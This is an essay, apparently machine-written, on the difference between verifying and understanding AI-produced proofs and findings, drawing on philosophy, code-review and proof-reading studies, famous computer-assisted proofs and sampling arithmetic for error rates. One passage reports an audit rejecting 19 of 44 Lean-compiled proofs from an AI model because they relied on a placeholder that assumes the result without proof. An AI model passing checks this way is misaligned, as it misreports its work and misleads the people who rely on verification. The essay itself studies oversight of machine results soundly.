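# Checking Machine-Produced Results versus Understanding Them

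## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

Checking a proof, program or scientific finding means studying it until one can say whether it is correct. Understanding it means being able to explain why it holds, challenge it, and use its ideas on new problems. This difference now matters in practice because AI systems produce proofs, programs, findings and designs with little or no human help in working them out, and faster than experts can study them. Close study of a single result can take an expert hours or months, so someone has to decide whether to use that time to find out how many results are wrong or to help people understand why the correct ones hold.

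### One sum, worked two ways

The sums of the first few odd numbers are squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The claim is that the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

A computer can quickly check that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n up to a million. This is strong evidence but not a proof, since infinitely many cases remain. Mathematical induction covers them all by showing that the claim holds for n = 1, and that whenever it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The first case is true because 1 = 1². For the step, suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. A reader can check every line of this proof and be certain of the result, yet have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares. The philosopher D'Alessandro makes this complaint about the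 proof in *Explanation in Mathematics*.

We can turn a square of n rows of n dots into the next larger square by adding an L-shaped border along two sides: n dots down one side, n along the other, and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 dots, the next odd number. For example, a square of side 7 needs 15 more dots to become a square of side 8. Every odd number is the size of one such border, so adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, must always give a square.

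The picture helps with new problems. For example, 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 15 is a square of side 8 with a square of side 3 missing from the corner, so the sum is 64 − 9 = 55. If a cube is built up in layers the same way, the successive shells contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so these numbers must add up to a cube, and they do (64). Someone comfortable with algebra could also derive these results from the induction, but nothing in the induction suggests looking for them.

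Some philosophers even prefer the induction. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, quotes J. R. Brown, who finds it more explanatory than the picture because the passage from n to n + 1 is what best characterises the natural numbers. Lange disagrees. He points out that the induction could start at 5 instead of 1 (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25), reaching larger cases by adding the next odd number and smaller ones by subtracting the last, since n² − (2n − 1) = (n − 1)². This proves the same theorem. But if the proof from 1 explains the theorem, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the proof from 5 explains it, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. Explanations cannot be circular, and the two proofs differ only in their starting point, so Lange concludes that neither explains the theorem. D’Alessandro reports Alan Baker's reply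 that the two-way proof is more of a patchwork, so it might explain less than the ordinary one. The dot picture arguably avoids the problem, because one can draw the finished square and divide it into nested borders all at once.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the proofs are valid, and they disagree only about which of them explains the result. So even for a sum that a child can do, the whole field accepts a test for correctness but not one for explanation. The lack of an accepted test for explanation will matter to anyone who tries to count how many results people understand.

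### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that the scientific record distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness somebody has checked by a method the field accepts, such as the authors' own validation, independent replication, or a computer's check of every step. An understood finding is a verified finding that people in the field can also explain, defend and contest. Replication shows that a result is robust, and a computer check shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but Heidari and Mohseni accept that neither quite establishes truth.

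Heidari and Mohseni split understanding into three dimensions, which the odd-number example can illustrate. Comprehension is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limits, such as why the border has 2n + 1 dots. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. Someone who has the picture can refute the claim that the first n even numbers also add up to a square, because the borders form a rectangle of n by n + 1. Retained capability belongs to the community and means that its members keep the skills to do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They can rebuild the argument from scratch, teach it, and extend it to cubes. Heidari and Mohseni think that comprehension often survives heavy reliance on AI while the other two decline. That is a plausible guess, but their paper is mainly an argument about what science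 is for and doesn't include a count of how many findings anyone understands.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) holds that a mathematician who goes through a proof line by line may learn that the result is true without learning why, and so verify it without even comprehending it. The paper describes a similar public case from July 2026, in which the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the bare construction looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote what he called a digestion of it. Digestion is a good name for turning a correct result into one that people can explain, teach and build on.

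A field can understand a result that no single person fully understands. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this collective understanding when it is spread across specialists who rely on one another, as long as those specialists are human and can together check and contest the whole result. Counting only the results that at least one person understands misses such cases, and it overstates the field's understanding when the only person who understands a result is about to retire.

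### Why someone's word is not enough

These labels reflect an older distinction between accepting testimony and grasping something yourself. A person who hears from a reliable colleague that the first n odd numbers add up to n² knows it, and people learn most of what they know this way. But hearing the result doesn't seem to be enough to understand it.

In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén defines scientific understanding as grasping how to correctly explain or predict aspects of a thing. Grasping includes being able to anticipate how the thing would behave in somewhat different circumstances, which separates people who understand an explanation from people who have memorised its steps. In his example, someone learns from a trustworthy source that a flagpole's height, the sun's position and the straight path of light together explain the length of the pole's shadow. That person knows the parts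 of the explanation but still could not work out the shadow's length at four in the afternoon. Dellsén also counts reliable prediction as partial understanding even when the predictor can explain nothing, as with a person who forecasts storms from a barometer, whereas Heidari and Mohseni also require an explanation.

Alison Hills also ties understanding to ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes her view that understanding why something is so takes "cognitive control" over the link between a reason and its conclusion, such as being able to draw further inferences from it. Someone who understands that a brick broke the window can infer that a raindrop would not have. Abilities are hard to teach through words alone, and few people learn to swim from a textbook. "Testimony alone is not normally enough", Hills writes, as quoted in Grimm's *Transmitting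 Understanding and Know-How* (2019). Grimm also quotes Myles Burnyeat's point that every schoolboy can know that certain propositions make up a proof of a theorem and yet fail to see how they fit together.

Grimm collects these views to dispute them, and he is right that people can sometimes get understanding on someone's word. If a friend tells you he is late because of traffic, you understand why he is late without any effort. But in Grimm's easy cases, the listener already knows nearly everything and lacks one piece. He compares handing over a corkscrew with handing over a box of its parts, and a long machine-made proof is like the box of parts, because readers still have to work out how it fits together. Heidari and Mohseni stress a further difference: a scientist who relies on a colleague's word is relying on someone who understands the result and can be questioned, but when everyone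 relies on a machine's output, there may be no such person.

### Two uses of the same hours

Suppose a laboratory releases a thousand proofs in a day and the experts in the field have time to study only twenty closely. They need triage, a rule for choosing which ones to study.

If they want to know how many of the thousand proofs are wrong, they should choose the twenty at random. Picking the most celebrated proofs would bias the estimate, because those may have received more care than the rest or may be riskier. If they want understanding, choosing at random wastes most of the effort on proofs that nobody will use again. Heidari and Mohseni would prioritize findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that bear on which goals people should pursue. One can also check a single result because it is important, but this gives no estimate of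 how many of the other 999 are wrong.

Checking and understanding also involve different kinds of reading. A checker reads only as closely as needed to reach a verdict, and can reject a proof for one fatal gap on page two. Even a correct proof can be checked one line at a time, but a person who wants to understand it needs to see how the whole argument works, including which ideas are essential and what would fail without a given assumption. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper that includes a strategy for living with machine-made proofs, recommends isolating manageable pieces of a long argument and rederiving them by more familiar methods, perhaps with an AI system's help. The hope, which goes beyond what checking requires, is that this yields new ideas or a simpler proof that people can absorb.

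Checking also ends, either at a verdict or, for a whole collection, once the estimate is precise enough for the purpose. Understanding comes in degrees, and Heidari and Mohseni describe it as an ideal that science pursues without fully attaining. Mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. The number theorist Fernando Gouvêa, quoted by D'Alessandro, says they do so because they want to know why the theorem is true. Anyone who sets aside time for understanding therefore has to choose a stopping point. A comprehension audit, which examines whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, could supply one.

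If experts check twenty randomly chosen proofs and find one wrong, they can roughly estimate the error rate among the 980 that nobody opened, and anybody can take that estimate on trust and act on it. If the experts work to understand twenty proofs instead, the field gains people who can lecture on those proofs and notice when a new claim conflicts with them. The other 980 remain as poorly understood as before, and the understanding of the twenty lasts only as long as somebody keeps teaching it.

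Machines can do much of the checking. In mathematics the usual tool is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or, increasingly, an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. This process is called formal verification. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, Lean's designers keep the checking program short enough for people to inspect, and new proofs can use a large shared library of theorems that have already been checked. Heidari and Mohseni are cautious about delegating most parts of research, but they permit the most delegation here.

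People still have some checking to do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one AI model on one benchmark, all of which Lean had compiled, because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result without proof. A program can search for that placeholder. Statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement matches what people meant by the original one, is harder to check. A definition may be slightly off, or the conditions may be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports the sizes of ten results that an AI laboratory published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes. With Lean checking those, people had to read only the statements, which came to 55.6 kilobytes, about 379 times less. But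 the statements contained 218 definitions written for the occasion instead of taken from the shared library, and judging those is the most delicate part of the work, which only an expert can do.

Understanding differs from checking because an AI system can help a person understand a result but cannot understand it for them. This is partly a matter of definition. Someone who thinks a machine's understanding is as good as a person's will see little more than a choice of words in the distinction. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves human ends only when humans have it.

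### Two quantities

In a defined collection of N results, such as every theorem that machines produce in a year, the error rate is the fraction that are wrong, and the understood share is the fraction that at least one person understands. If people can come to understand K results in the year, the understood share cannot exceed K/N. If K is 50, the share can be at most 10 per cent in a year with 500 results, and at most 0.1 per cent in a year with 50,000. This limit does not affect the error rate, which depends on how well the machines work and how many mistakes the checks catch.

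Understanding a result requires verifying it, so suppose for simplicity that every understood result is correct. Then all the wrong results are among those nobody understands, and the error rate e can be at most 1 − u, where u is the share of results that are understood. A field that understands 95 per cent of its results can be wrong about at most 5 per cent of them. As u falls towards zero, this limit rises towards 1, so reliability has to come from something other than understanding. Random checks can estimate the error rate in a collection of any size, but lowering it requires better production or the repair of mistakes. The central question is whether any triage rule can keep e both low and known as u goes to zero and, if so, whether people will have lost something they should mind losing.

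## Did checking and understanding go together before AI?

Checking and understanding partly went together before AI. Before computers could check proofs, people checked them by reading, and anyone who reads a proof closely enough to judge it usually learns something about why it works. On this view, checking also produced understanding, without anyone having to set aside time for it, and every correct result was understood by at least one person, the author who thought of the proof. If that is right, handing the checking to machines removes this source of understanding.

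AI has already weakened the argument's claim about authors. Chuma and colleagues report Terence Tao's observation that some people who get results from AI systems cannot answer questions about those results. But even before AI, reviewers and referees often checked less closely than the argument assumes, and they needed a good deal of understanding before they could check well. Mathematicians also accepted a few famous results that no single person, not even an author, had worked through in full.

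### Reading code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the product. Teams do this mainly to catch mistakes, so it is a good place to look for understanding as a by-product of checking. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen review discussions by subject.

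Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44 per cent of the programmers ranked it first. Only 8 per cent ranked passing on knowledge first, although all but one of the interviewees mentioned it without being asked. But only 14 per cent of the review comments were about defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a case the author had overlooked. Twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Questions and answers about what a change did and why were the second most common kind of comment.

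Bacchelli and Bird conclude that reviews are less about defects than people expect and that they also spread knowledge of the code. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly taught somebody something, usually by pointing the author to documentation. The other evidence that reviews spread knowledge is what developers told Bacchelli and Bird, who admit that this is not "hard evidence". Counting comments probably understates the learning, since a reviewer can learn from a change without writing anything, and reviewers often went to talk to the author in person. It may also understate the value of checking, because one comment that catches a security hole can be worth more than fifty about variable names.

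I find another of their results more telling for the joint-product argument, though it gets less attention.

 

The programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one per cent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 per cent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle bugs. Reviewers who didn't know the code looked for obvious errors or commented on formatting. So reviewers needed some understanding of the code before a review, as well as gaining more from it. A team had to keep people who knew the code if it wanted good checking. Without them, it could still hold reviews but get little checking or understanding from them.

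### Reading proofs

Mathematicians often read proofs without checking them. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine successful researchers at one American university for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011). All nine said they read published proofs for ideas to use in their own work. Six said they sometimes also read to see whether a proof was correct, though some of them may have been thinking of refereeing. Two said they did not read to see whether a proof was correct, and one of them explained, "If it's in a journal, I assume it is."

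Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) then put similar questions to 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) reports that 74 per cent agreed that they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better without checking it. Seventy-two per cent said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it, and 83 per cent said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a journal proof because they trusted its author. Mathematicians have little choice but to trust some results, since no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out.

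Journals ask referees to check papers, but Greiffenhagen (2024) found that referees typically don't read them line by line. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, most of them editors of mathematics journals. Referees check the parts of the argument they expect to be difficult and anything that looks suspicious. Often a paper has only one referee. One of the nine mathematicians in the earlier interviews said that even when refereeing, he may look for the main idea and, if it works, assume that the details probably will too.

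This may work fairly well, even though it sounds careless. Greiffenhagen repeats a half-joking estimate by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that half of all published mathematics papers are flawed, while Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite scholars who believe that most published theorems are true anyway. If both are roughly right, something other than checking every step keeps the theorems reliable. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that mathematicians are better at judging whether a method could prove the result than at checking the details. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston also attributes the reliability of mathematics to people thinking critically about ideas. Referees, like Microsoft's reviewers, seem to find mistakes using what they already understand.

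These are mostly reports by mathematicians about themselves, which can mislead. In the survey, 92 per cent said they often skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked the eyes of ten mathematicians as each read a paper from their own field. None skimmed, meaning that none reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the time. Mathematicians may not skim, or they may consider even an hour's reading a skim. The evidence on trust is also mixed. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment in which 190 mathematicians rated how persuasive an argument was. Those who knew it came from the eminent J. E. Littlewood rated it over 17 points higher out of 100. But the argument was not a proof, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters used simple proofs.

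### Four colors

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that other mathematicians could follow, but they took eleven years to notice that it was wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a correct proof in 1976, but nobody could read all of it.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in that map. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the number of arrangements as 1,936. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could replace the map with a smaller one and turn any four-coloring of the smaller map into a four-coloring of the original. The smaller map needs only four colors, because the original was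 the smallest that needed five. So the original needs only four as well, which is a contradiction.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a complaint from the dispute that followed that no exposition of the proof could let a sufficiently patient reader work through and verify it. The essay also quotes Appel and Haken's own description of their argument as "logically very simple", with all the complexity in the combinations. Both descriptions are fair, because a paragraph can convey the plan of the proof, but nobody can work through every case by hand.

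Yu and Jia report that mathematicians had two worries, that the program might contain a bug and that a truth might mean less if nobody could see why it held. Thurston thinks the controversy had little to do with the first worry, and that people mostly believed the theorem and the proof but also wanted to understand it. Later events fit his distinction, though they don't show what people felt in 1976. Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof in 2008, according to the chronology in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018). That largely settled the worry about bugs. But the computer still works through a long list of cases, so the formal proof hardly helps anyone understand why four colors are enough.

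Mathematicians understand the four-color theorem in part. Appel and Haken could explain and defend their strategy, and others could improve on it, but nobody can say why all the cases come out right, except that a computer tried them. Kempe's failed proof raises a different difficulty for the joint-product argument. Mathematicians understood his ideas well enough for Appel and Haken to build on them a century later, but for eleven years that understanding didn't expose his error.

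### Packing oranges

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. The referees were not fully certain that it was correct, and Hales published an abridged version in 2005 that Davenport and colleagues list as "uncertified". Expert reading was supposed to both check the proof and produce understanding, but it had failed to settle whether the proof was correct. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which announced a formal proof in 2014. The formal proof settled whether the conclusion follows, but people still had to judge the wording of the formal statement.

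Nobody could learn the proof by reading the formal version. Yu and Jia report that an argument of a few hundred printed pages grew to about half a million lines of code, which the checker expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Reading a hundred million steps at a thousand an hour would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years.

Even so, people had to understand the argument to write it in formal language, so Flyspeck is a poor example of verification without understanding. The same was true of the odd order theorem, a result about symmetry whose original 1963 proof runs to 254 pages. Gonthier led the team that formalized it by 2012. Davenport and colleagues report that he worked more from two later books, which simplified and clarified the argument, than from the original. People had therefore understood and simplified the argument before it was formally verified.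 That order is no longer necessary now that AI systems write formal proofs themselves, as they did repeatedly in 2026.

### Ten thousand pages

The odd order theorem was an early step towards a much larger result, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. According to *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* (2019), the proof took a large community at least half a century and fills more than 10,000 pages across dozens of articles.

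The proof's completion date is also unclear. The group theorist Daniel Gorenstein wrote that it was complete in February 1981, but Hales notes in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that essential work went on for decades. He quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who complained in 2004 that he had spent years arguing with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. Mathematicians finished the last special cases only that year. So for over twenty years, many experts treated the classification as proved when part of the proof was missing.

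A proof could have human authors without anyone understanding all of it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* says that the proof had about a hundred authors and that no one person has read it all, while Weber and colleagues say more cautiously that few have. Each author understood a part, and the specialists could explain and defend the proof between them, so the field understood it collectively in Heidari and Mohseni's sense.

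Understanding of this kind depends on particular people. Greiffenhagen cites the historian Alma Steingart, who found that much of the work on finite simple groups circulated through personal and often informal communication instead of published proofs. Hales writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that the project "consumed an entire generation of group theorists". A mathematician who was thirty when Gorenstein made his announcement is now about seventy-five, and the people who know how the parts of the proof fit together may die before they pass that knowledge on.

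Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon responded by collecting, simplifying and rewriting the proof. This work began in 1985, and *Big Math and the One-Brain Barrier* gives an estimate of 5,000 pages for the new version. A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), is working towards a formal proof in Lean and acknowledges discussions with Lyons and Solomon. If it succeeds, mathematicians will no longer have to worry about gaps, but they will still need people who can teach the proof. Keeping this theorem understood has already taken forty years of deliberate work, which is evidence against the idea that understanding came automatically.

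### The field that emptied

Thurston's own career shows that a field can lose understanding even when its results are correct and their author fully understands them. His first subject was foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. As a young mathematician he proved major theorems faster than he could write them up, including one that settles which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the field. They advised others to stay out of it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

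He insists that plenty of interesting, approachable questions remained, and blames two other things. First, his papers assumed background that few readers had, so students found the key proofs very hard to learn. Second, he had thought people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. By the time he wrote his essay, he believed few mathematicians understood anything close to what people in the field had known at its height.

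When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he worked differently. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved it for a large class. But he put most of his effort into explaining the background and his ways of thinking. He mailed lecture notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months and gave many talks. At a workshop in 1980, he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to analysts, and that for other parts the times were reversed. He was slow to publish theorems he could already prove, which left other people room to find their own proofs and get credit.

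Thurston's papers containing the main parts of the proof drew almost no feedback. Mathematicians accepted the result quickly anyway, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had explained it to. Many of them gained a working understanding of the subject, and it flourished. Thurston expected his proof to become obsolete once somebody proved the whole conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later proved it by a different method. The way of thinking that Thurston taught was useful for much longer than his proof.

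This is Thurston's account of his own career, and three-dimensional spaces may have been a richer subject. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked the essay, warned in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to the needs of others. Their warning is a good reason to doubt his claims about what mathematicians in general want, but a weaker reason to doubt that people left the field. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) supports his claim that the field wasn't exhausted. His 1976 paper had called for further work, especially by more geometrical methods, because his own methods made the foliations hard to picture. More recently, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected new results, so the damage was at least partly reversible.

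Thurston's experience suggests that K, the number of results people can come to understand in a year, depends on N, the number produced. The limit K/N on the understood share treats the two as independent. Thurston drove away some of the people who would have absorbed his theorems by producing them faster than others could follow. More people came when he slowed down and explained his work.

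## Can the error rate stay known while the understood share falls?

If we assume for now, despite Thurston's experience, that people can come to understand the same number of results each year however many the machines produce, then the understood share falls as output grows. Experts can still know the error rate in the sense that they can keep showing it is below a chosen limit, because the number of random checks needed barely depends on how many results there are.

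### Why 299 checks are enough

Experts can test whether fewer than 1 per cent of a year's results are wrong by checking a random sample. If exactly 1 per cent are wrong, each result they draw is correct with probability 0.99, and n in a row are correct with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, and it would be lower still if more than 1 per cent were wrong. If experts check 299 results and find no errors, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

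In general, to show that the error rate is below p with confidence 1 − d, the experts need enough clean checks to make (1 − p)ⁿ no larger than d. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 checks. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of checks is close to 3/p when p is small, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Raising the confidence requires fewer extra checks than tightening the limit. For example, 99 per cent confidence in the 1 per cent limit takes 459 checks.

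The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula. Whether 100 results out of 10,000 are wrong or 100,000 out of 10 million, the first draw has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding a mistake. Size matters a little in small collections, because experts don't draw the same result twice, and each correct result they set aside leaves the wrong ones slightly more concentrated. This reduces the number of clean checks they need to 258 for a collection of 1,000 results and 294 for one of 10,000. They never need more than 299.

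Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of results, and uses the word "confidence" carefully. The 95 per cent means that the method would pass at most one in twenty of the collections whose error rate is 1 per cent or more. It is not the probability that this year's collection is good, which also depends on how good such collections usually are. If 99 of every 100 collections had an error rate of 1 per cent and the other had no errors, about five bad collections would pass along with the good one, so most that passed would be bad.

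### A hundred thousand hours

Suppose a field has 100,000 expert hours a year for close study, roughly the working time of fifty people. Checking a result takes 10 hours, and understanding one takes 200. These figures are illustrative. If the experts spend 3,000 hours checking 300 results, the other 97,000 hours are enough to understand 485. If machines produce 10,000 results that year, people understand 4.85 per cent of them.

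Now let output keep doubling while the experts' hours stay the same, and suppose that their 300 checks come out clean every time.

| Doublings of output | Results in the year | Understood share | Understood share if each result takes 20 hours | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4.85% | 48.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 0.61% | 6.1% | 1% |
| 6 | 640,000 | 0.076% | 0.76% | 1% |
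| 10 | 10,240,000 | 0.0047% | 0.047% | 1% |

After ten doublings, people understand about one in 21,000 results. The experts still understand 485 results a year, and the limit on the error rate hasn't changed. This proves that people can keep the error rate below a known limit while the share of results that anyone understands falls towards zero.

Making results easier to understand only delays the fall in the understood share. If better explanations cut the time needed to understand a result from 200 hours to 20, people could understand 4,850 results a year, or 48.5 per cent of the original 10,000. But after 3.3 doublings, output would be ten times larger and the share would be back to 4.85 per cent. To keep the share at 4.85 per cent through all ten doublings, the time an expert needs per result would have to halve with each doubling, from 200 hours to under twelve minutes.

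The assumed time per check matters much less. Ten hours may be too few even when a computer has checked the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes a 223-line formal statement that a specialist could read in an afternoon, but certifying that it means what mathematicians intended would take the specialist days. If every check took 40 hours, 300 checks would still leave time to understand 440 results.

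That paper has a similar model and draws a gloomier conclusion. It calculates the number of results produced by dividing the money spent on machines by the cost of generating each result, and the number audited by dividing the available expert hours by the hours each audit takes. Only the cost of generating a result is falling, so the audited share shrinks, and a computer's certificate becomes weaker evidence that any person has judged the statement. This is right about individual results. After ten doublings, the chance that experts have opened any particular one is about 1 in 34,000, so random checks cannot settle a dispute about a particular theorem. But the audited share can shrink without making a random sample less reliable for estimating the average.

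Heidari and Mohseni also expect the understood share to fall. They propose that each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood findings it will accept. However, a falling share may be a poor measure of that gap if most of the new results hardly matter.

### A limit is cheaper than a measurement

The table assumes that no sample contains a mistake, which is likely only if the true error rate is far below the 1 per cent limit. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, a sample of 299 will be free of mistakes only 22 per cent of the time. For samples to be free of mistakes in nineteen years out of twenty, the true rate would have to be about 0.017 per cent, or one wrong result in 5,800.

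If the sample contains one mistake, the experts can no longer claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, though it may still be. They could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but they would then need 473 checks. They can't plan for 299 and go on to 473 only if a mistake turns up, because a collection with an error rate of 1 per cent would then have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Industrial inspectors do use plans with a second sample, such as those in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans*, but these set the permitted number of defects for both stages in advance.

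Estimating the error rate precisely takes far more work than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within a fifth of its value, at 95 per cent confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures. If about 1 per cent of results are wrong, experts would need about 9,600 checks to find that many mistakes. In the collection of 10 million, this would take 96,000 of their 100,000 hours and leave time to understand 20 results instead of 485. If the experts spend only a small share of their hours on checking, they can know that the error rate is below a limit, but not precisely what it is.

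### When a sample fails

Measuring an error rate does not lower it. If the experts find and correct three mistakes in a sample from 10 million results, any mistakes outside the sample remain. To maintain reliability, they need a rule for handling the results they did not check.

Factories have long had such rules. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of the American standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the military's early use of the method to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors tested a random sample and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. The handbook stresses that the main purpose was to make this decision, not to estimate the lot's quality. It also distinguishes sampling plans, which are one-off tests of a lot, from long-run quality control.

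When a test doesn't destroy the product, inspectors can check every item in a failed lot and remove all the defects, as they do under the plans in the ASTM standard that protect average quality. This keeps quality high because lots with many defects nearly always fail and get cleaned, while lots with few defects do little harm when they pass. If a large lot arrives with an error rate of p and has to pass 299 clean checks, the average rate after inspection is about p(1 − p)²⁹⁹, which is never more than about 0.12 per cent, whatever the value of p.

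But experts would have to clean a failed collection. At 10 hours per result, a collection of 10,000 would take all 100,000 expert hours available that year. If the collection doubled ten times and the yearly expert hours stayed the same, cleaning it would take 1,024 years.

The experts would then have to refuse the whole collection until its producers had found the cause of the mistakes, made repairs and passed a new random sample. The sample has to be new because the producers will certainly have fixed the mistakes that the first one exposed. The experts also have to limit the number of attempts or insist on evidence of a real repair, because a producer who kept resubmitting an unchanged collection with a 1 per cent error rate would probably get it through within 14 tries.

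In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a comparable rule for comprehension audits of staff at AI companies. They use the same arithmetic to plan the audits. If 5 per cent of contributions would fail, 45 random audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 have a 99 per cent chance. A failure would pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. The company would commit to these consequences in advance.

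Such a commitment would be harder to keep for the 10 million results. If 2 per cent were wrong, rejecting the collection would mean giving up 9.8 million correct results, some of them perhaps already in use. People would have a strong incentive to accept the 2 per cent error rate after all.

### A hundred thousand wrong results

A 1 per cent error rate means 100 wrong results in a collection of 10,000 and 100,000 in a collection of 10 million. Someone who uses one result picked at random faces the same risk in both cases, but a society that uses all of them is exposed to a thousand times as many mistakes in the larger collection. To be confident that no more than about 100 results were wrong after the smaller collection had doubled ten times, it would need about 307,000 checks that found no errors, which would take thirty years of the field's expert time. A fixed number of checks is therefore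 enough to confirm a fixed error rate, but not to confirm that the number of mistakes has stayed the same as output grows.

The experts could stop trying to understand the results and spend all their hours checking them. If 10,000 checks found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.03 per cent, but up to about 3,000 of the 10 million results could still be wrong.

The error rate also counts a trivial slip and a deadly one equally. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million results set the doses of medicines. A random sample of 300 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of them. If all 1,000 were wrong and no others were, the overall error rate would be 0.01 per cent, and the sample would probably contain no errors. The experts could draw a separate sample from the results about doses, but each extra sample takes time from other work.

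Even a separate sample helps little when the feared mistake is grave and very rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish that the cars are safe enough, and that developers also need other kinds of evidence. In the running example, showing that fewer than one result in a million would cause a disaster would take about 3 million checks that found no such result, or 300 years of the field's time.

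An error rate estimated from a sample also applies only to the collection the sample came from. Checking three hundred theorems from one year's output can't show how reliable the same system's programs are, or how reliable next year's theorems will be if a new system produces them. Random sampling also requires a complete list of results, and the published ones may be only the successes. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* objects that the laboratory behind the ten results of August 2026 did not say how many problems it had attempted or how it had selected them. Experts could check all ten and count the errors without learning how often the system would mislead someone who gave it a problem of their own. The paper asks laboratories to publish this information, partly so that others can estimate how much expert checking the output will need.

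### Competent checkers and separate results

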